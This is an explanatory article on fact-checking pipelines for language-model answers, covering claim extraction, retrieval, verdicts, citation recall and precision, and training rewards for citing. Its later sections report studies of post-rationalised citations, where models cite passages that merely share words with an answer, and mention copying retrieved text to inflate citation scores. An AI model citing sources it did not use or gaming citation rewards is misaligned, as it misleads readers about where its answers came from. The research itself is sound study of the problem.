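# Fact-checking pipelines for the output of language models: finding sources, writing citations and handling disagreement between checkers

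## How a fact-check stage works and what it produces

A fact-check stage is the part of an AI system that compares an answer from a language model (the answering model) with outside sources. It splits the answer into claims small enough to judge one at a time, searches for passages relevant to each claim, decides whether they support it, and attaches citations or corrections.

Developers add a fact-check stage because language models produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent prose as true ones. Human annotators checked about 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat for a test collection named FavaBench. According to Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers and 65.5% of Llama2-Chat's contained at least one hallucination. Those models are old and newer ones will have different rates, but readers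 still can't identify a false statement from its wording alone. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use Wikipedia's term for the remedy, verifiability, which means that every statement about the world should have a source that a reader can open and that supports it.

The order of the steps comes from journalism. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes how professional fact-checkers decide whether a claim is worth checking, look for an earlier fact-check, gather evidence, reach a verdict, and write an article presenting the evidence. A stage that checks model output can skip the first step. Liu and colleagues hold that every generated statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a statement that is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

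Suppose a user asks about the Eiffel Tower and the answering model drafts this: "The Eiffel Tower, designed by Gustave Eiffel, was finished in 1889 and is 330 metres tall." Of the three claims in that sentence, only the date is as easy to check as it looks.

### From a sentence to claims

Claim extraction starts with ordinary sentence splitting, and a language model does the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, divide the work into three steps. In selection, the model decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and trims away what is not; had the draft called the tower "magnificent", the adjective would go. In disambiguation, it looks for words with no clear referent and for grammar that allows two readings, and resolves them from the surrounding text if most readers would resolve them the same way. When it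 cannot, the whole sentence drops out, including parts that nobody could misread. Between 2.4% of sentences (with DeepSeek-V3) and 5.4% (with Mistral Large) met that end. Decomposition then turns what is left into separate claims. The tower sentence yields three:

- Gustave Eiffel designed the Eiffel Tower.
- Work on the Eiffel Tower finished in 1889.
- The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall.

Splitting has no natural stopping point, and finer claims do not reliably give better verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split until it yields "California exists", and the tower sentence could likewise yield "The Eiffel Tower exists".

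Each claim also has to make sense alone, because the search engine and the checker (the model, program or person that judges the claim) will receive it without the paragraph around it. Some claims obviously lack context. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of real claims with evidence from the web, gives the example "unemployment is rising", which lacks a country and a date. Missing context is harder to notice in a claim that seems complete, such as "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith was talking about electric vehicles, a search may turn up his opposition to regulating AI or healthcare, and the checker will call an accurate claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore treat missing context as a problem only if adding it would reverse the verdict.

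By that test the height claim is incomplete because it gives neither the date nor the way the height is measured. The Council on Vertical Urbanism's *Eiffel Tower* page lists 300 metres to the architectural top, which excludes antennas, and 330 metres to the tip, which includes them. The tip reached 330 metres only in March 2022, when a helicopter lifted a new radio antenna onto the peak (Reuters, *Eiffel Tower grows six metres after new antenna attached*, 2022). So "330 metres tall" was false of the tip in 2021 and has never been true of the architectural height. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) accounts for such changes by defining support for a sentence paired with a time, not for a sentence alone. A careful extractor would add the date and the words "counting its antenna".

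The design claim has a different problem, which this step would probably miss. Its grammar and names are all clear, but it is unclear how much of the work counts as designing.

### Finding passages

The pipeline then turns the claim into one or more search queries. AVeriTeC's annotators wrote questions for this purpose, about 2.6 for each of 4,568 claims, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that a good question is useful as a search query even without a good answer. The wording matters a good deal in the tower example. "Did Gustave Eiffel design the Eiffel Tower?" tends to bring up pages that put those words together, while "Who drew the first plans for the Eiffel Tower?" leads to his engineers.

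Those annotators could search only for pages older than the claim, so that later knowledge would not leak into the fact-checking test. A stage that checks a new draft should instead prefer the newest page, at least when the claim is about a height.

Retrieval, the search itself, often runs in two passes, first over whole pages and then over passages. The pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) gets the five most relevant pages from Wikipedia's search interface and ends with the five best pieces of evidence from Wikipedia. Boonsanong and colleagues search Google for each claim, download the top results, and keep the sentence closest to the claim along with a few sentences before and after it. They compared several ways of choosing that sentence by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed errors against false alarms. On ChatGPT's answers, matching by keywords scored 0.46 and the best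 method of matching by meaning scored 0.84.

They also examined 30 of their tool's wrong verdicts. Retrieval failures caused 16, badly extracted claims 8 and bad judgement 6. The sample is small, and the tool used an early model, gpt-3.5-turbo, for all its language tasks. Still, a stronger judge could at best have abstained on most of the 16, because the evidence it needed had not been retrieved.

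A search for the Eiffel Tower's height returns pages that disagree. Great Towers' *Eiffel Tower* still says "324 meters today!", and WorldAtlas' *How Tall Is the Eiffel Tower?* gives the same figure, including antennas. Reuters gives 330 metres. The passage in AP's *Eiffel Tower Grows Even Higher* is the most useful because it gives both heights and attributes the increase to the antenna. Ranking by similarity doesn't particularly favour that passage over the outdated ones.

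### Reaching a verdict

The checker then compares the claim with the evidence. It may be a large language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, or an entailment model, which is a smaller model trained to tell whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The usual test of support, from Rashkin and colleagues, is whether an ordinary listener would accept the statement "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s is the sentence being checked.

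Systems differ in the labels they allow. *Stick to What You Know* builds its training data with two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so a claim that the evidence contradicts gets the same label as a claim that the evidence doesn't mention. AVeriTeC labels the first kind "refuted" and the second "not enough evidence", which is an abstention. It also has a label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, which covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out.

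Assigning these labels is hard even for people. When new annotators found their own evidence for 100 AVeriTeC claims and judged them again, agreement on the verdict was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists model results on the collection's 500 development claims. GPT-4o got 53.2% right without any evidence, and InFact, which gives the same model stored web articles, got 72.4%. Journalists mostly pick false claims to check, so 61.0% of the 500 claims are refuted, and answering "refuted" every time would have scored higher than GPT-4o did without evidence.

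The verdict on the tower's date is "supported". Great Towers lists an inauguration in March 1889. Zeitoun (2016), in *Who Built the Eiffel Tower?*, doesn't give the year it was finished but says that work began in January 1887 and took 26 months, so a checker with only that passage has to add the months to get the year. Rashkin and colleagues accept this kind of evidence, though they list arithmetic as one of the things that make support hard to judge.

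A mechanical rule gets the height claim wrong. Boonsanong and colleagues' tool weighs all evidence equally and computes a credibility score by dividing the number of supporting passages by the total number of passages. Reuters and AP support 330 metres, but Great Towers and WorldAtlas do not, so the claim scores 0.5, which the tool colours orange for medium credibility. The claim is true, and the two dissenting pages are out of date. "Conflicting evidence" would also be a poor verdict, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues meant it for sources that interpret events differently, and these sources do not differ in how they interpret the antenna. The right label is "supported", but a checker will reach it only if it takes dates into account.

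The design claim does deserve the "conflicting" label. Zeitoun credits Eiffel with the design of the tower, but a few paragraphs later writes that two engineers in his company, Émile Nouguier and Maurice Koechlin, designed it while Eiffel "initially showed little interest". A French government page, Chemins de mémoire's *The Eiffel Tower*, dates the two engineers' idea to June 1884. House of Switzerland's *Maurice Koechlin, the Swiss who designed the Eiffel Tower* calls Koechlin the "true creator", Great Towers names Stephen Sauvestre as architect, and Google Arts & Culture's *The birth of the Eiffel tower* credits the winning project to all four men. More searching will not settle this, because the pages hardly disagree about what happened. The claim is true if "designed by" means that the project was Eiffel's and came out of his company, but false if it means that he worked out the tower's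 form.

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) gives a model the original claim, its sub-claims and all the evidence together, and the model returns one justification and one verdict instead of judging each sub-claim separately. For the tower sentence, that verdict would have to cover a date that is easy to check, a height that changed and a disputed credit.

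### Citing and repairing

A citation needs the right position as well as the right source. A citation to Great Towers at the end of the tower sentence would support the date but contradict the height. Liu and colleagues note that when a citation mark follows two statements, it is often unclear whether it applies to both or only to the last. It is safer to place one citation after each claim, in this case Great Towers or Zeitoun after "1889" and AP after "330 metres tall".

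Some systems do this work in a separate step. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in the competition that Struß and colleagues organise, cleans the evidence, retrieves and groups passages, writes an article and then post-processes the citations. Its writing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives the human fact-checkers' verdict beforehand and writes the article to match it. Another entry, *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), audits the citations after the text is written.

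Some products flag doubtful claims, while others rewrite them. Boonsanong and colleagues' tool leaves the text unchanged and colours each sentence red, orange or green. Readers can also untick a source and see how the score changes; without Great Towers and WorldAtlas, the height claim goes from 0.5 to 1. A system that rewrites claims could reasonably change the draft to: "Gustave Eiffel's company designed and built the Eiffel Tower, finishing it in 1889. Since March 2022 it has stood 330 metres tall, antenna included." This version adds a claim, the date of the antenna, so it should go through the fact-check stage again.

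### Four questions about a citation

People who ask whether a citation is "real" may mean any of four things.

Checking a citation can mean checking whether the source exists. A fabricated reference gives a title or web address for a source that never existed. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes these references as relatively easy to spot and associates them mainly with models that have no retrieval, such as early versions of ChatGPT.

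Another possible question is whether the source supports the sentence. Answering it takes a human reader or an entailment model, and most published scores measure this support.

It is harder to find out whether the model used the source. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when a user asks for the capital of Germany. It may have taken the answer from the page it cites, or it may have answered from its training and then found a page that agrees, which makes the citation post-rationalised. It may even cite a page about Berlin's night-life because the word "Berlin" occurs there. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. You can't tell from the finished text whether the document had that effect, because a model that wrote "1889" from memory and then attached Great Towers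 would produce the same text as one that relied on the page. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to confirm the date. Wallat and colleagues worry more about law and medicine, where the documents are complex, a simple check of support may not be enough, and misplaced trust can do real damage.

The last question is whether the source is right. If the draft had given 324 metres and cited Great Towers, the source would exist and support the sentence, and the model might well have used it, but the sentence would still be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of sources to other measures.

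### Citation recall and citation precision

Two numbers summarise how well citations support a text. Liu and colleagues defined both for AI search engines:

*citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that need a citation*

*citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence ÷ all citations*

A citation helps if it fully supports the sentence by itself. If no single citation does, but the sentence's citations together support all of it, each one that supports part of it also helps. Both recall and precision are necessary because either is easy to inflate. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

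Take an invented answer of five sentences:

1. "The tower is 330 metres tall." It cites Reuters, which fully supports it, and the House of Switzerland passage on Koechlin, which has nothing to do with height.
2. "Work began in January 1887, and an antenna added six metres in March 2022." It cites Zeitoun for the start and AP for the antenna. Each covers half, and together they cover everything.
3. "Two million people visited in the first week." It cites Zeitoun, who has two million visitors in six months.
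4. "Gustave Eiffel had an office at the top." It cites nothing.
5. "Would you like to know more?" It needs no citation.

Four sentences need a citation and two have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the five citations, Reuters and the two in the second sentence, Zeitoun and AP, help support their sentences, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Neither score measures whether a sentence is true. The sentence about the office is true but lowers recall, and changing the first sentence to "324 metres" and citing Great Towers instead of Reuters would leave both scores the same.

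Liu and colleagues paid people to make these judgements, while *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses an entailment model. For recall, the program joins all the passages that a sentence cites and uses the model to test whether they entail the sentence. For precision, it rejects a citation as irrelevant if the passage cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining passages still can without it. It also rejects every citation on an unsupported sentence. On the invented answer, assuming the entailment model makes no mistakes, precision is again 60%, but recall drops to 2/5, or 40%, because the program averages over every sentence and gives the closing question, which cites nothing, a zero instead of leaving it out. Liu and colleagues would also count a citation to a third page that repeats half of what two other pages already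 establish, while the program would reject it.

Papers also use the terms differently. Struß and colleagues define "citation completeness" as the share of the supplied evidence that an article correctly cites. An article can score well on this measure and still contain sentences with no source.

### Four views of what makes the output trustworthy

People disagree about which part of a fact-checking pipeline readers should trust. Some think the model should cite sources as it writes, with the sources available to it, so that a citation has some chance of recording where the statement came from. Others think a checker should split the finished draft into claims and look for evidence, because readers need a source that supports the claim, whether or not the model used it. People who distrust any single checker prefer to run several and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Others want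 to rely on language models as little as possible and have ordinary programs look up every reference in catalogues and databases.

They disagree about whether a citation must record the model's work or only help the reader, and whether a model can judge text that it or a similar model wrote. They also disagree about whether different checkers make different mistakes, and how much more a lookup can check after confirming that a source exists.

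Working systems mix these approaches. Gao and colleagues had models cite as they wrote, and in one variant they sampled four answers and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as measured automatically. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which several agents search the web in parallel and a lead agent combines their findings into a report. A separate citation agent then reads the report and the documents to decide where citations belong.

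## The case for citing sources while the answer is written

Suppose the answering model receives a question and five numbered passages, writes its answer from those passages, and can cite them only by number. A program then turns each number into a link. Because the model never writes a title or web address in a citation, it cannot cite a made-up source. Each sentence comes with a source, so the reader can check the answer one sentence at a time.

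People who favour this design also argue that if a system looks for sources only after writing its answer, the citations cannot record how the model reached that answer. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design.

The same restriction works for academic references. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to find the paper that should be cited at a given point in a scholarly text. The model has five actions for searching and reading, and it must answer with a paper it has already retrieved through the Semantic Scholar index. Its answer is therefore always a paper in the index, though it may be the wrong one.

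This protection covers only the citation itself. If a retrieved page mentions a book that doesn't exist, the model can still repeat the title in its prose. A program also has to ensure that every citation points to a retrieved passage, because a model that writes its own citation marks can type "[7]" after receiving only five passages.

### From WebGPT to ALCE

The idea of citing sources while writing an answer is about five years old. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser, saved quotations from the pages it opened, and wrote answers that cited them. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with verbatim quotations. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes both as systems that learned from human feedback or annotations, which take time and money to collect, especially for long documents.

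Gao and colleagues devised their automatic scoring of citations for the ALCE benchmark (2023). Once a program could grade citations, developers could also use the grades to train models, and much of the recent work does something similar.

### How Anthropic's Citations feature works

Developers can now buy this design ready-made. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a Claude API feature that developers use by attaching documents to a request and turning citations on.

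The service first cuts each document into chunks, the smallest units Claude can cite. It cuts plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude can cite several sentences together but, according to Anthropic, not part of one. A developer who wants other units, such as transcript turns or list items, can send the text in blocks, which the service leaves as they are.

Claude then reads the chunks and the question and writes its answer, marking citations in a compact internal format. A program converts each mark into a record with the quoted text, its position in the document, and the document's number and title. The position is a range of characters for plain text, pages for a PDF, or blocks for custom content.

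Anthropic's example pairs the document "The grass is green. The sky is blue." with a question about both colours. In the response, "the grass is green" points to characters 0 to 20 of document 0, and "the sky is blue" points to characters 20 to 36. Counting starts at zero and excludes the end position, so the first range covers twenty characters, including the space after the full stop. The program copies the quotation from the document, so Claude cannot misquote it. Developers don't pay output charges for the quoted text.

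In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee covers only where a citation points. When a developer uses the feature to extract values from a document, Anthropic advises checking that each field has a value and a citation, because the service guarantees neither. A prompt that asks only for JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few or no citations. The feature cannot cite scanned PDFs without extractable text.

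A developer can also send a title and background information, such as a page's date, with each document, but Claude can only read these fields, not cite them. In the Eiffel Tower example, if the outdated page's date appears only in those fields, a reader who follows the citation will see "324 meters today!" without learning the date.

Developers can also use the feature with retrieval by passing search results to Claude as citable blocks. Anthropic says that Claude then cites them without special prompting.

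Public evidence on how well the feature works comes mostly from the company and its customers. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature beat most custom-built alternatives in internal tests, raising "recall accuracy" by up to 15%. The head of Endex, which makes software for financial firms, reported a fall in "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. His figure combines two problems, so it doesn't show how much of the 10% was invented sources. A fall to zero is plausible, though, because the program, rather than the model, writes and formats the pointers.

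### What the training rewards measure

Much of the 2025 and 2026 research uses reinforcement learning to train models to cite. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns about citing therefore depends on what the score measures, which in most of this work is whether the cited sources support the claims.

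Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research answers and published their citation reward in full. A judge model rates each cited claim on support (1 for full, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none) and on whether the source is relevant (1 or 0). The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is zero if either rating is zero. A claim without a citation scores 0 if the judge thinks it needs one and 1 if not. Then:

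*citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited source numbers that exist*

Suppose an answer makes three claims about the tower. The first has a source that fully supports it and scores 1. The second has a relevant source that partly supports it and scores 0.67. The third needs a citation but has none, so it scores 0. The average is 0.56, and if both source numbers exist, the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4, or about 0.73. A model that generated all three claims from its training and attached the passages afterwards would get the same reward. If every claim cited an existing but irrelevant source, the reward would still be 0.4.

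It's also unclear how much this reward contributed. On a benchmark of scientific questions that grades citations as well as content, the model's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3 after reinforcement learning. But when Shao and colleagues branched a training run and switched off the citation reward in one branch, the two branches performed about equally well. They credit the gains to the other main part of the reward, a list of marking criteria for each question that they keep updating during training. Those criteria can also penalise the model for copying retrieved text word for word, a trick that raises citation precision. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses an adapted version of the same citation reward.

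The evidence of a benefit is better for hard search questions, whose answers depend on finding several linked facts. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) break each question into those facts. A fact counts only if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of supported facts connects it to the final answer. A correct answer scores 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many facts count compared with the best attempt at the same question, while a wrong answer scores nothing. The program reads at most 20 cited pages, so that the model can't raise its score by citing everything.

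On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 24.8 after training with a reward for well-supported steps and 18.9 after training on correct answers alone, when both versions could work with long contexts. So rewarding well-supported steps can also improve the answers.

Other rewards adjust the same basic measurement. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) has a judge check whether the cited documents contain every step needed for the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant citations. *MCite-RL* (2026), which works with images as well as text, compares training with and without a citation reward. Citation precision keeps improving with the reward, but rises only slightly and soon levels off without it.

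Models also need to learn which sentences should have a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compares models' and people's choices on 5,192 Wikipedia sentences and finds agreement only in the low 60s on average. Models choose sentences with numbers or personal names less often than people do. This is a problem for a sentence like the one about the tower, which consists of a name, a year and a measurement. Training on people's preferences improved the models by 5.76% on average.

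Chuang and colleagues are the exception in this group, because their reward tests whether the model relied on the cited text. They delete the cited sentences and measure how much less probable the model's own statement becomes. Then they keep only the cited sentences and measure how much of the probability is left. If r is the statement, C the full context and E the cited sentences, the sum of the two measurements is:

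*reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)*

The reward is high when the cited sentences make the statement likely and the rest of the context does not. In one example, a statement about a government report drew on the report's sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's original citation, which left out 302 and wrongly included 305, scored 0.547, compared with 0.578 for the correct set.

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that others had already trained to cite. When they sampled ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, the model's citation F1, which combines recall and precision, rose from 73.8 to 77.5. It reached 79.1 when they trained the model on such choices and sampled again. The preferred citations were slightly longer, so without a correction for length, the model learned to cite more text instead of better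 text. On one of the five datasets, precision was 82.3 with the correction and 62.9 without it.

GPT-4o graded those citations for support, so the gain shows that rewarding reliance also yields better-supported citations, but not how many of them were faithful. The deletion test is also less informative when the model has another source for a fact. If the model remembers that the tower opened in 1889, deleting the passage with the date hardly changes the probability of "1889". The same happens if an uncited passage also gives the date.

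### Correct citations and faithful citations

The pointers in Claude's citations show that the quoted passage is in the document, and the reader can judge whether the passage supports the sentence. They cannot show whether Claude used it to write the sentence, although Anthropic's announcement promised references to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses".

The main objection to relying on citations written with the answer is that a citation can be correct without being faithful. The document may support the statement even though the model didn't rely on it. Readers can't tell this from the finished text, so Wallat and colleagues propose tests that change the documents. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, a model that relied on it should change its statement or turn to other evidence or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material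 elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change either.

Wallat and colleagues tried the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from the model's answers, appended each one to a document that the model had not cited for it, and ran the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Among those, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else. They conclude that post-rationalisation is probably common.

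### The planting probe

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this experiment on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that the original lacked. Their probe has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The experimenters copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences, choosing the four with the most characters, and append them to a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. They change nothing else and ask again.
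3. A program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

The passage the model originally cited stays in the context throughout, so the model should switch to another passage only if it chooses citations by matching words rather than meaning.

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave essentially the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

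A count of such switches can mislead, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it cites the same passage without the planted words:

*attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)*

When the four words are added to an uncited passage, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing them restores the original context exactly, and the model writes its original answer again because it always picks the most likely next word. The experimenters chose the passage because that answer did not cite it for the claim. They checked that removal restored the original context, and the control rate was above zero in only 6 of 10,720 records, where an answer repeated the same sentence.

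They also replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted words in the replacement. This control needed new runs because an out-of-place passage might attract a citation by itself, which happened in 17 of 7,625 records (0.2%).

The control makes the most difference when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a collection of real search questions:

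| Where the words went | What the program counted | With the words | Without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An uncited passage | A citation for the same claim | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| A passage from another question | A citation for the same claim | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| A passage cited for another sentence | A citation anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 |
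| A passage cited for another sentence | A citation for the same claim | 9 of 69 (13.0%) | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

The high raw rate for citations anywhere in the answer, 79% to 90% across the four datasets, is an artefact of how the experimenters chose the passages, not evidence of post-rationalisation. They picked passages that the original answer had cited, so the rate is 100% without any planting, and planting can only lower it. When the program counts only citations for the claim whose words the experimenters planted, the attributable rates are between 10.6% and 19.7%, and only one dataset has enough questions for a reliable figure.

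Wallat and colleagues used this kind of planting to measure their 55% on Command R+, so how much of it is post-rationalisation depends on how strictly they matched citations to claims. Their 57% for uncited documents doesn't have that problem, but it excludes answers in which the planted phrase did not reappear. Khan and Bhuyan count every answer, and they found that the four words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even without planting, because the model wrote them the first time. The two experiments also differ in model, prompt and choice of words, so the gap between 57% and 14% doesn't show that the smaller model is more faithful.

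The rates for uncited passages, Khan and Bhuyan's main measure, were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and gets longer answers, and four datasets are too few to tell which difference explains its low rate. All four rates are clearly above zero, but the rate on any one dataset is weak evidence of how the model cites in general.

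A more innocent explanation for the switches is that the model may have been following the prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages. After the planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but did not check a sample by hand to see how often it applies. It explains the Joker case poorly, because the planted fragment breaks off before it names a role. It would work better for a fragment that contained a whole fact, such as "Koechlin designed the tower". Khan and Bhuyan also put the planted words at the end of the passage every time, so a habit of citing whatever comes last could account for some of the effect.

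### Rewarding correct answers

If post-rationalisation came from weak reading, a model that got better at answering from sources might do less of it. Khan and Bhuyan tested this on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers, and R-Search also got rewards for steps in its search. Here are the attributable rates for uncited passages:

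| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved measurably. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points with 80% probability, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the tests could have missed one of two or three points. In the only statistically significant difference, R-Search did worse than the base model, following the planted words on RAGTruth 3.0 points more often (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). Its rate was higher on the other datasets too, but the difference became weaker when Khan and Bhuyan changed how they planted the words or counted how often the models followed them.

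The likely reason is that the reward did not depend on citations, so an agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage still received the full reward. Citation precision rose slightly in *MCite-RL*'s run without a citation reward. This is compatible with the explanation, because precision measures whether the cited passage supports the answer, while the probe tries to measure whether the agent used it.

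The comparison has two weaknesses. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but here they got five fixed passages from a keyword search, so the experiment can't show how they cite when they search for themselves. The fixed passages may also be why Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

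Khan and Bhuyan propose using the probe in training. The trainer would plant words from the model's own answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalise it if the citation moved. This needs no judge model, but they have not tried it.

A study of the internals of a different model gives some idea of why answering and citing might not go together. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, each once with a passage that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant passage. They then copied internal activations, the numbers that the network computes for each word, from one run into the other to see which ones determined whether the model opened a citation bracket.

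In their example, the passage is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for the capital of Uganda. The activations on the word "Uganda" in the question were enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The activations on the answer itself were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may cite because a name in the question matches a name in the passage, through a process that runs alongside answering.

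They could also control the two separately. Strengthening by 20% the components involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. Their detailed analysis covers one small model and questions built on a single sentence pattern, so it doesn't show that larger models decide this way.

### When a post-rationalised citation is good enough

Defenders of these citations can reply that most readers only want to know whether a source supports the sentence, as with the date of the tower. People also cite this way when they look up a reference for something they already know.

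The reply holds when the passage states the claim plainly and the reader opens and understands it. It doesn't hold for the Joker citation, because the altered passage doesn't support the answer. Khan and Bhuyan worry that a reader would see familiar words in the passage and accept the citation. A careful reader or a good entailment model should still reject it, so a pipeline should check whether the passage supports the answer, whatever caused the error.

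The reply is much weaker for the legal and medical documents that Wallat and colleagues worry about. A reader given a citation to a long clinical paper may have to trust that the model drew its answer from that paper, but the model may have cited it only because it mentions the same drug.

Post-rationalisation can also hide disagreement between sources. A model that recalls a figure of 324 metres can find and cite a page that gives it, without considering newer reports of 330 metres. A reader who opens the page finds the number and has no reason to look further. The citation also passes a check of whether the page supports the claim, because the model searched for a page that supported it.

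Finally, some users need to know where an answer came from so that they can correct it. Suppose a company changes a figure in its manual and expects answers that cite the manual to change too. If the model had been giving the figure from memory, it may keep giving the old one with a working citation to the updated page. The company can discover this only by testing whether the model uses the manual, for instance by changing the figure in a copy and asking the question again.

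## The case for checking a finished draft and adding sources afterwards

An answering model that cites as it writes can cite only the passages it has been given. If those include Great Towers but no newer page, the model will write the outdated figure of 324 metres for the height of the Eiffel Tower, and its citation will support the sentence. A separate pass over the finished draft can search again for each claim, find pages that contradict it and correct the figure.

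Checking a finished draft requires only its text, so it works on drafts written by people or by any model, including one that cannot search. A developer can also replace the answering model without rebuilding the checks. Even *C²-Cite* (2026), which trains a model to cite as it writes, acknowledges that adding citations afterwards suits models that have not been trained to cite, though the second stage takes more computing.

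Supporters accept citations added after a claim is written, as long as a good source confirms the claim. Giving a model passages in advance also doesn't guarantee that it will stick to them. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which models given passages added information that the passages lacked, ignored them or contradicted them. A draft that already has citations therefore needs checking too.

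### From RARR to SAFE

RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, was an early system that both found sources for a finished text and corrected it. Most of its steps are prompts to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters:

1. PaLM reads the draft and writes questions about everything in it that needs a source. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
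2. Google Search returns five pages for each question. A program cuts them into passages of four sentences, and a small model picks the most relevant one.
3. PaLM works out how the draft answers the question and how the passage answers it, then decides whether the two agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM finds the words at fault and rewrites them. A program rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half the text.
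5. The system attaches up to five passages to the result as its sources.

One of the worked examples in the prompt is a draft with the claim that the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds an article in which the interval is about two hours, and the edit changes only that figure.

The third step prevents needless changes. When Gao, Dai and colleagues removed it, the system changed a sentence about how the crown-of-thorns starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, replacing ocean currents with ballast water because a page on invasive species described ballast water as a major pathway for marine species in general. Even the full system made some bad edits. It changed the network that aired *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC to MeTV after finding a page about reruns. It also corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five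 to four, but left in the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

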